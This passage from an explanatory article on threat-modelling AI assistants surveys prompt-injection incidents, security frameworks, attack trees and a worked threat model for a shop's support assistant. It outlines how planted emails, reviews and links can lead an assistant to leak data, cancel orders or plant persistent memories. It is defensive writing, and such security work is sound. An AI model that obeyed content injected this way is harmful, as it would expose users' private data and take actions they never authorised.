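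Brodt and colleagues also favour asking the user before an assistant saves a memory or takes a high-impact action. Having to press Enter to submit a prompt supplied by a link was already a kind of confirmation, but the CoSnitch link bypassed it.

An assistant company can also fix its servers for all users at once. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch that way, without users installing anything, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. People who ran the vulnerable mcp-remote program had to update it themselves. Central repair is an advantage over older software, but it helps only after the company acts. Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch, and until then users could do little except disconnect their accounts or avoid suspicious links.

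The strongest objection to blaming automation is that the damage depends on permissions. The thieves who stole Drift's tokens from Salesloft exported customer records in bulk without tricking a model. Lilli's open endpoints would have been dangerous even on a site with no chatbot. In the example of Anna's click, the 24,000 records were within reach because one product had access to three accounts. A backup program with the same access would have put them at equal risk if an attacker had taken control of it.

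The objection explains most of the reach but little of the chaining. A backup program copies files to one place and has no function for finding passwords and sending them to an address given in an email. An assistant accepts new tasks in ordinary language, so an attacker can use its permissions in ways its developers never wrote code for. Narrower permissions limit both reach and chaining, because a chain cannot use an account that the assistant cannot open.

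### Which effects researchers have measured

| Effect | Best evidence | Still argued |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Demonstrated when Copilot read mail in a connected Gmail account | How much a typical user exposes |
| Chaining | Demonstrated by Reprompt's series of transfers after one click | How often such chains succeed against current products |
| Persistence | Measured in OpenClaw, where the worm survived restarts in 90 of 90 trials | How long planted memories last among real users |
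| Spread | Measured on test networks of email assistants and agents | Whether a worm could sustain itself among the public |
| Faster discovery | Measured on a test network, with a live case at McKinsey | How large the advantage over skilled people is |

None of these studies tests amplification directly, because none compares an assistant with an ordinary application that has the same flaw and the same permissions. TicketOracle came close by varying the model while keeping the application fixed, but it had no version without a model. Researchers could test amplification directly by giving a webmail site and an assistant the same mailbox, attacking both with the same forged request, and counting the messages that leave each.

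## What a threat model for an AI assistant should cover

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system and what its owner will do about it. It names the assets worth protecting, the attackers who might want them, the entry points where an attacker can supply input, and the trust boundaries between the system's parts. It should also state the acceptable loss, which is the harm the owner will tolerate because preventing it would cost too much. A shop might accept that its assistant sometimes gives the wrong opening hours, but not that one customer can read another's address.

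Nagaraja and Bahsi observe in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) that most security work on language models studies threats to the model or its interface in isolation. A threat model limited to the model's inputs and outputs does not cover Hacktron's route through a help forum, the thieves who used Drift's tokens, or the faulty cache that showed ChatGPT users each other's conversation titles, because none of these involved a malicious prompt or a bad answer.

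### What the main frameworks list

The best-known risk lists come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the risks in this order: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (giving an assistant more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires), compromised suppliers, poisoned data or models, runaway use of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as the developer's instructions, flaws in the data stores that an assistant searches by meaning, and improper output handling.

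OWASP based about 75% of its 2026 ranking of LLM risks on practitioners' votes and the other 25% on 7,714 recorded incidents, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the numbers would look the same if practitioners overrated the risk.

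The order also matters less than it seems. Improper output handling, which includes displaying a reply without sanitizing it, fell from fifth place to tenth because other risks dominate the incident records. A team that addressed only the top five would miss the flaw that let scripts run in DeepSeek's chat page.

For assistants that have tools and memory, OWASP tells teams to also use its companion list for agents, released in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). OWASP tied the list's first three entries to known problems: hidden prompts that redirect an agent, as in EchoLeak; legitimate tools that an agent uses destructively; and leaked credentials that let an agent act far outside its job. Many of these risks have older equivalents. Singh and colleagues matched the 2025 LLM list to the standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found a counterpart for every entry except misinformation. Excessive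 agency, for example, corresponds to missing authorisation and authentication, which engineers already have tests for.

ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, catalogues attack techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label for the strength of evidence behind each technique, so a team can tell which ones have worked only in research. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe more than 45 additions, many of them for agents, and a move to monthly releases. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on the OpenClaw agent to ATLAS to find the techniques they share, since blocking one shared technique can stop several attacks. MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer systems, ATT&CK, gained AI-focused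 techniques in October, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, takes each part of a system in turn and goes through six kinds of threat. Applied to a shop's assistant, they might be:

- **Spoofing:** a thief sends Anna's session cookie.
- **Tampering:** a visitor rewrites the assistant's earlier replies.
- **Repudiation:** nobody can prove who saved a false memory.
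- **Information disclosure:** the order tool returns another customer's address.
- **Denial of service:** a visitor uses up the month's model budget.
- **Elevation of privilege:** a stranger's review cancels Anna's order.

STRIDE examines parts separately, so it can miss an attack that combines them. For example, the shared-link takeover of ChatGPT accounts combined the graph and the preview, neither of which was dangerous alone.

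The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its profile for generative AI cover how a whole organisation can assign responsibility and manage risk. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) objects that such frameworks do not account for systems that keep making decisions by themselves. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, considers NIST's older cybersecurity guidance still relevant to the underlying infrastructure. That guidance includes detecting, responding to and recovering from attacks, which a team can easily forget when it works from a list of attacks.

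| Framework | What it contains | What the team must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's LLM list | Ten kinds of risk in applications built on models | Ordinary login and session flaws |
| OWASP's agentic list | Ten risks of systems that act | Limits for each of its own tools |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques, with evidence labels | Which techniques its product is exposed to |
| STRIDE | Six threats to check for each part | Attacks that combine several parts |
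| NIST guidance | Duties and controls for an organisation | Rules for particular tool calls |

A small team could start with a diagram and STRIDE, then use the OWASP lists to check for anything it missed. ATLAS is more useful to a company with people who simulate attacks.

### Attack trees for a clinical assistant

An attack tree puts an attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, so it can show how faults in different parts combine. In a March 2026 paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi build such trees for a hospital assistant that answers patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. The attacker's three goals are to interfere with medical procedures, leak records and block access to them. Five branches lead to the first goal.

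| Branch | What gives the attacker an opening | Attack | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Control of what reaches the model | Malicious instructions, direct or through a tool | 7.5 |
| Session mismanagement | Weak login checks, poor separation of users, old context left behind | Session hijacking or fixation | 7.5 |
| Orchestration errors | Weak login checks, unchecked task data or shared memory | Injected tasks, poisoned memory, fake tools | 7.5 |
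| Model tampering | Access to model files that nobody verifies | Poisoning, replacing or copying the model | 7.5 |
| Web interception | Weakly protected traffic | Changing messages in transit | 5.9 |

The scores use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the ten-point scale behind the published severity of flaws such as EchoLeak. Its exploitability formula estimates how easy one step is:

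E = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user action

Each setting of a factor has a fixed value: 0.85 for access over the network, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.44 for high complexity, 0.85 for an attack that needs no privileges, and 0.85 for one that needs no action by the user. The researchers took the settings for each step from a similar published flaw.

An attacker can start the prompt-injection branch in five ways. Malware on the user's device scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. A stolen login and a malicious user each score 2.84, intercepted traffic scores 2.22, and a stolen programming key scores 2.07. The attacker needs only one of these and will choose the easiest, so this stage takes the highest score, 3.89. The second stage, injecting the prompt, also scores 3.89. The attacker has to complete both stages, so the path takes the lower of their scores, which is also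 3.89.

The calculation counts harm only once, at the goal. CVSS gives a serious loss of integrity a value of 0.56, which the formula multiplies by 6.42 to get 3.60. Adding 3.89 gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

The researchers then recalculated the score with different defences.

| Defences | Opening | Injection | Path | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
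| Protect users' devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Protect all five openings | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Filter and mark off the model's input | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protect all openings and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Injection is rated harder in the third row, even though nothing there protects the model. This is because the paper's rule counts a step as complex if most of the openings that lead to it are complex to exploit.

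That rule can understate the risk for an assistant that reads email. EchoLeak's attacker did not need any of the five openings, because anyone can send an email. Suppose the hospital adds "send an email" as a sixth opening with a score of 3.89, and protects the other five. Three openings are now complex and three are simple, and the paper's rule treats a tie as complex, so the final score is 5.9. But better logins for doctors do not make it harder to send an email. If the injection keeps its original 3.89, the final score is 7.5, the same as with no defences. The tree's score is only reliable if its list of openings is complete, and a hospital that trusted the 5.3 would have spent its money on the wrong defences.

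The results for orchestration are more useful to a developer. Runtime checks alone, such as a list of permitted tasks and signed replies from tools, cut that branch's score from 7.5 to 5.3. Protecting every entry point as well did not lower the score further.

These scores are estimates, and the researchers did not attack a working system. They recommend using the scores to compare defences, since so many branches start at 7.5. Audit logs don't change the score, because a log doesn't make the first successful attack any harder, so a team that ranked its work by score alone would never add logging.

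### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A team can screen a design before drawing an attack tree by checking whether it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal never to allow an agent all three at once. For example, it suggests that an email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders or write only to approved recipients.

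Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is similar but broader. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three capabilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

Both rules flag EchoLeak. Copilot read email from strangers, had access to company files and could make the browser load an outside image. Removing any one of these would have stopped the theft. Only the Rule of Two flags the malicious review that makes an assistant cancel Anna's order. No data leaves the shop, so the trifecta is incomplete, but the assistant reads a stranger's text, has access to Anna's data and can make changes to her account.

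Neither rule protects against a stolen login. The rules limit what untrusted content can do, but if a thief logs in as Anna, the assistant treats the thief's requests as hers. It will hand over her files even if it reads nothing written by strangers.

A design can follow a rule such as the Rule of Two and still allow harm. In Kaya and colleagues' test, a visitor made a shop's chatbot post a suspicious link in a staff Slack channel. A bot with no access to private data could do this without breaking the rule. Limiting an assistant to trusted senders also leaves a gap, because the Morris II email worm travelled in messages between people who already wrote to each other.

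The rules are still worth applying because a product manager can check a design against them in a minute, and a design that fails needs attention before anyone builds it.

### A worked model for a shop's support assistant

Suppose a kitchen goods shop has an assistant that answers customers by chat and email. It can look up orders, summarise product reviews and send email from the shop's address. It fails both rules because it reads strangers' messages, has access to customers' records and can send messages outside the shop.

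The shop's main assets are customers' addresses and orders, their conversations, and its reputation as an email sender. It considers attacks from visitors, people who write reviews or emails, thieves with stolen logins, and outside companies whose code runs on its pages. Forough and colleagues add the cloud operator, which is easy to omit and may be able to read data while the assistant is using it. The shop accepts that risk because it already trusts the same operator with its order database. It also accepts some wrong answers and up to £20 a day in wasted model use, but not any single fault that exposes more than one customer's records.

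| Component | Attacker-controlled input | Authority held | Worst outcome | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login session | A stolen cookie | One customer's orders and chats | A thief learns her address | Cancel sessions on the server; ask again before sensitive changes | Log out, then send the old cookie |
| Chat history | Earlier messages, if the browser returns them | What the model takes as already agreed | A forged refund approval | Keep history on the server | Alter an old reply and resend it |
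| Order lookup | The order number | Read access to orders | Every customer's address leaks | Take the customer's identity from the session | Request another customer's order |
| Email | Any incoming message | Sending as the shop | Private data or fraud goes out in the shop's name | Fixed recipient; links only to the shop | Make the model name an outside recipient |
| Streamed reply | Reviews and emails that the reply repeats | The chat page's origin | A script or image leaks the chat | Check each piece after parsing and before display | Split a dangerous tag in two and record all requests |
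| Shared chat | A conversation someone else wrote | The reader's login | Account takeover | Use an origin with no login | Open a link while logged in and look for a session |
| Embedded widget | The page around it | The customer's chat | A leak on one partner's site | A separate frame with its own rules | Repeat the display tests on every host |
| Outside scripts | Code from an analytics company | The chat page's origin | Conversations reach advertisers | No such scripts on chat pages | Reopen and delete a chat, then search the traffic |
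| Audit log | Text in the events it records | Evidence for investigators | Nobody can trace an attack | Record tool calls where the assistant cannot edit them | Reconstruct a planted attack from the log |
| Recovery | Stolen tokens and planted memories | Restoring normal service | The attacker keeps access | Revoke tokens and remove memories by source | Run a timed drill |

Email needs more thought than chat because it has no session to identify who is asking, and a stranger can forge the sender's address. If someone writes as Anna about order 7310, the server should look up only that order and send the answer only to the address stored with it. If the sender is a forger, they learn nothing, and Anna gets an email she did not expect.

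This closes the route by which data could reach a stranger, but the forger's message might still make the model include a link to a fake payment page, and Anna would receive it from the shop's real address. The server should therefore use a fixed layout, remove every link that does not lead to the shop, and limit how many replies one order can trigger. Customers who have lost access to their old mailbox will have to phone.

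For reviews, the shop can borrow a design from *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group. The model that talks to Anna and can use tools never sees the reviews. It writes a placeholder in its reply, a second model with no tools summarises the reviews, and ordinary code replaces the placeholder with the summary. A malicious review can then spoil the summary but cannot cancel an order. The drawback is that the main model doesn't see the summary either, so it can't answer when Anna asks, "Which of those complaints are recent?"

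The widget appears on the websites of other businesses, such as a cookery school that recommends the shop. Embrace The Red argues that widget makers need an explicit agreement with the host about who prevents leaks. The shop can rely less on that agreement if it serves the widget in a frame from the shop's own domain, because the frame then has its own Content Security Policy (CSP), whatever the host page allows. A hostile site might still embed the frame, cover it with a picture and trick Anna into pressing a hidden "Cancel order" button, an attack called clickjacking. The shop can prevent this by telling browsers which sites may embed the frame.

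The log should record each tool call, the customer's identity, the result, any approval and the sources the model had already read. Without the sources, an investigator could see that the assistant sent an email but not which message caused it. Staff who read the log also need protection, because an attacker's text may contain a script that runs in a badly written log viewer. The log is also an asset to protect, since it reveals what customers asked about, so the shop could keep references to messages instead of full copies and delete them after a few months.

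The order of recovery steps matters because an attacker who is still logged in can replant a false memory after staff delete it. Staff should first disable the affected tool, then cancel sessions and tokens, then remove the false memories and check what the assistant did with them. A separate switch for each tool lets customers keep asking about opening hours while the email tool is off. In a drill, one employee could plant a harmless false memory and another could measure how long it takes to find every reply it influenced.

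### Whether the model counts as a security boundary

None of the controls in the shop's table depends on the model refusing an attack. Security specialists disagree about how far to take this principle. Nccdavid treats the model as a potential attacker and would deny it anything an attacker should not have. Taken literally, that rule would prohibit an assistant from reading its user's mail. His more practical advice is to give the model no more access than the person using it has.

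According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 guide recommends designing the application on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, calls for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". The Frontier Model Forum agrees that fixed controls are essential but doubts that they can balance safety and usefulness by themselves. It would add training, and classifiers that look for attacks.

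The case for counting the model as a defense is that it keeps improving and that some harms have no other remedy. If a fake review makes the assistant tell Anna that a safe kettle has been recalled, no permission check will prevent it. Fixed rules also contain mistakes. Copilot's link filter was ordinary code, and it failed because its programmers had overlooked one way of writing a link.

But a mistake in code is easier to fix permanently. Once the programmers add the missing form, the filter will catch it every time. A model that refuses 99.9% of malicious emails will still obey about ten out of 10,000, and nobody can predict which ten. The shop may find that rate acceptable if each of those emails can only produce a wrong answer, but the rate is useless if each could expose the whole order database. A threat model can therefore assume that the model makes successful attacks rarer, but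 it should base the worst outcome on what the application permits.

Some designs rely less on the model making the right decisions. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted language. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules. A stranger's email can supply data for the program but cannot add steps to it. This design suits a request like "send Tom the quarterly figures" better than "do what Tom's email says", where the steps are in the email.

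### Testing with an obedient model

The direct way to check the application is to assume that the attacker has already won over the model. Testers can replace it with a short script that returns whatever tool call or reply the attacker would want. For the shop, the script might:

1. Request order 7310 while Ben is logged in. The tool should return the same message as for an order that doesn't exist.
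2. Send Anna's address to an outside mailbox. The server should ignore the recipient and use the stored one.
3. Reply with an image whose address contains part of the chat. The browser should send no request.
4. Call the order tool 500 times in a minute. The server should stop it after a set number.

Running each test once usually gives a clear result, and the shop can repeat the tests whenever its code changes. The results also remain valid if the shop switches to another model. Testing a real model gives less certain results. If an attack works 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts will all fail about 37% of the time.

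The shop still needs tests with the real model to estimate how often attacks succeed and to check whether honest customers get what they asked for. Cunningham and Dotter describe ready-made scripts that test organisations' chatbots for prompt injection and let the tester choose the model. Nccdavid recommends giving outside testers the system's documentation, its initial instructions and access to someone who knows the design. The tests are slow and their results vary, so testers who have to guess how the system works will cover less of it in the same time.

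The obedient script won't find faults like ChatGPT's mixed-up cache, which would have passed all four tests because the model's behavior didn't cause it. To find such a fault, a tester needs to use two accounts at once and cancel one account's requests partway through.

### Scope of bug bounties

Bug bounties pay outsiders to find flaws that the company's own tests missed, and the programme's scope determines where they may look. A company that excludes a supplier's server, as OpenAI did with its hosted forum, could ask the supplier for permission to include it or give researchers a separate copy to attack. It should at least accept reports about its own login system when the attack starts with a flaw in a supplier's system.

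The rules should also define what counts as a flaw. A programme that paid for every strange or offensive answer would be flooded with reports, so it is reasonable to exclude prompt injections that only change the text of a reply. Excluding all prompt injections would go too far, because it would also exclude EchoLeak. A better test is whether the attack gave someone data or an action that the application should have refused. Paying for the final effect also encourages researchers to report combinations such as the graph and the preview, neither of which would have earned anything alone.

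Researchers need limits too. The shop could give them two test accounts with invented orders, and tell them to stop once they have used one account to read a record from the other. The shop should also say how long it expects them to wait before publishing. Microsoft paid Johann Rehberger for the Copilot font leak 78 days before it finished fixing the flaw, according to Embrace The Red.
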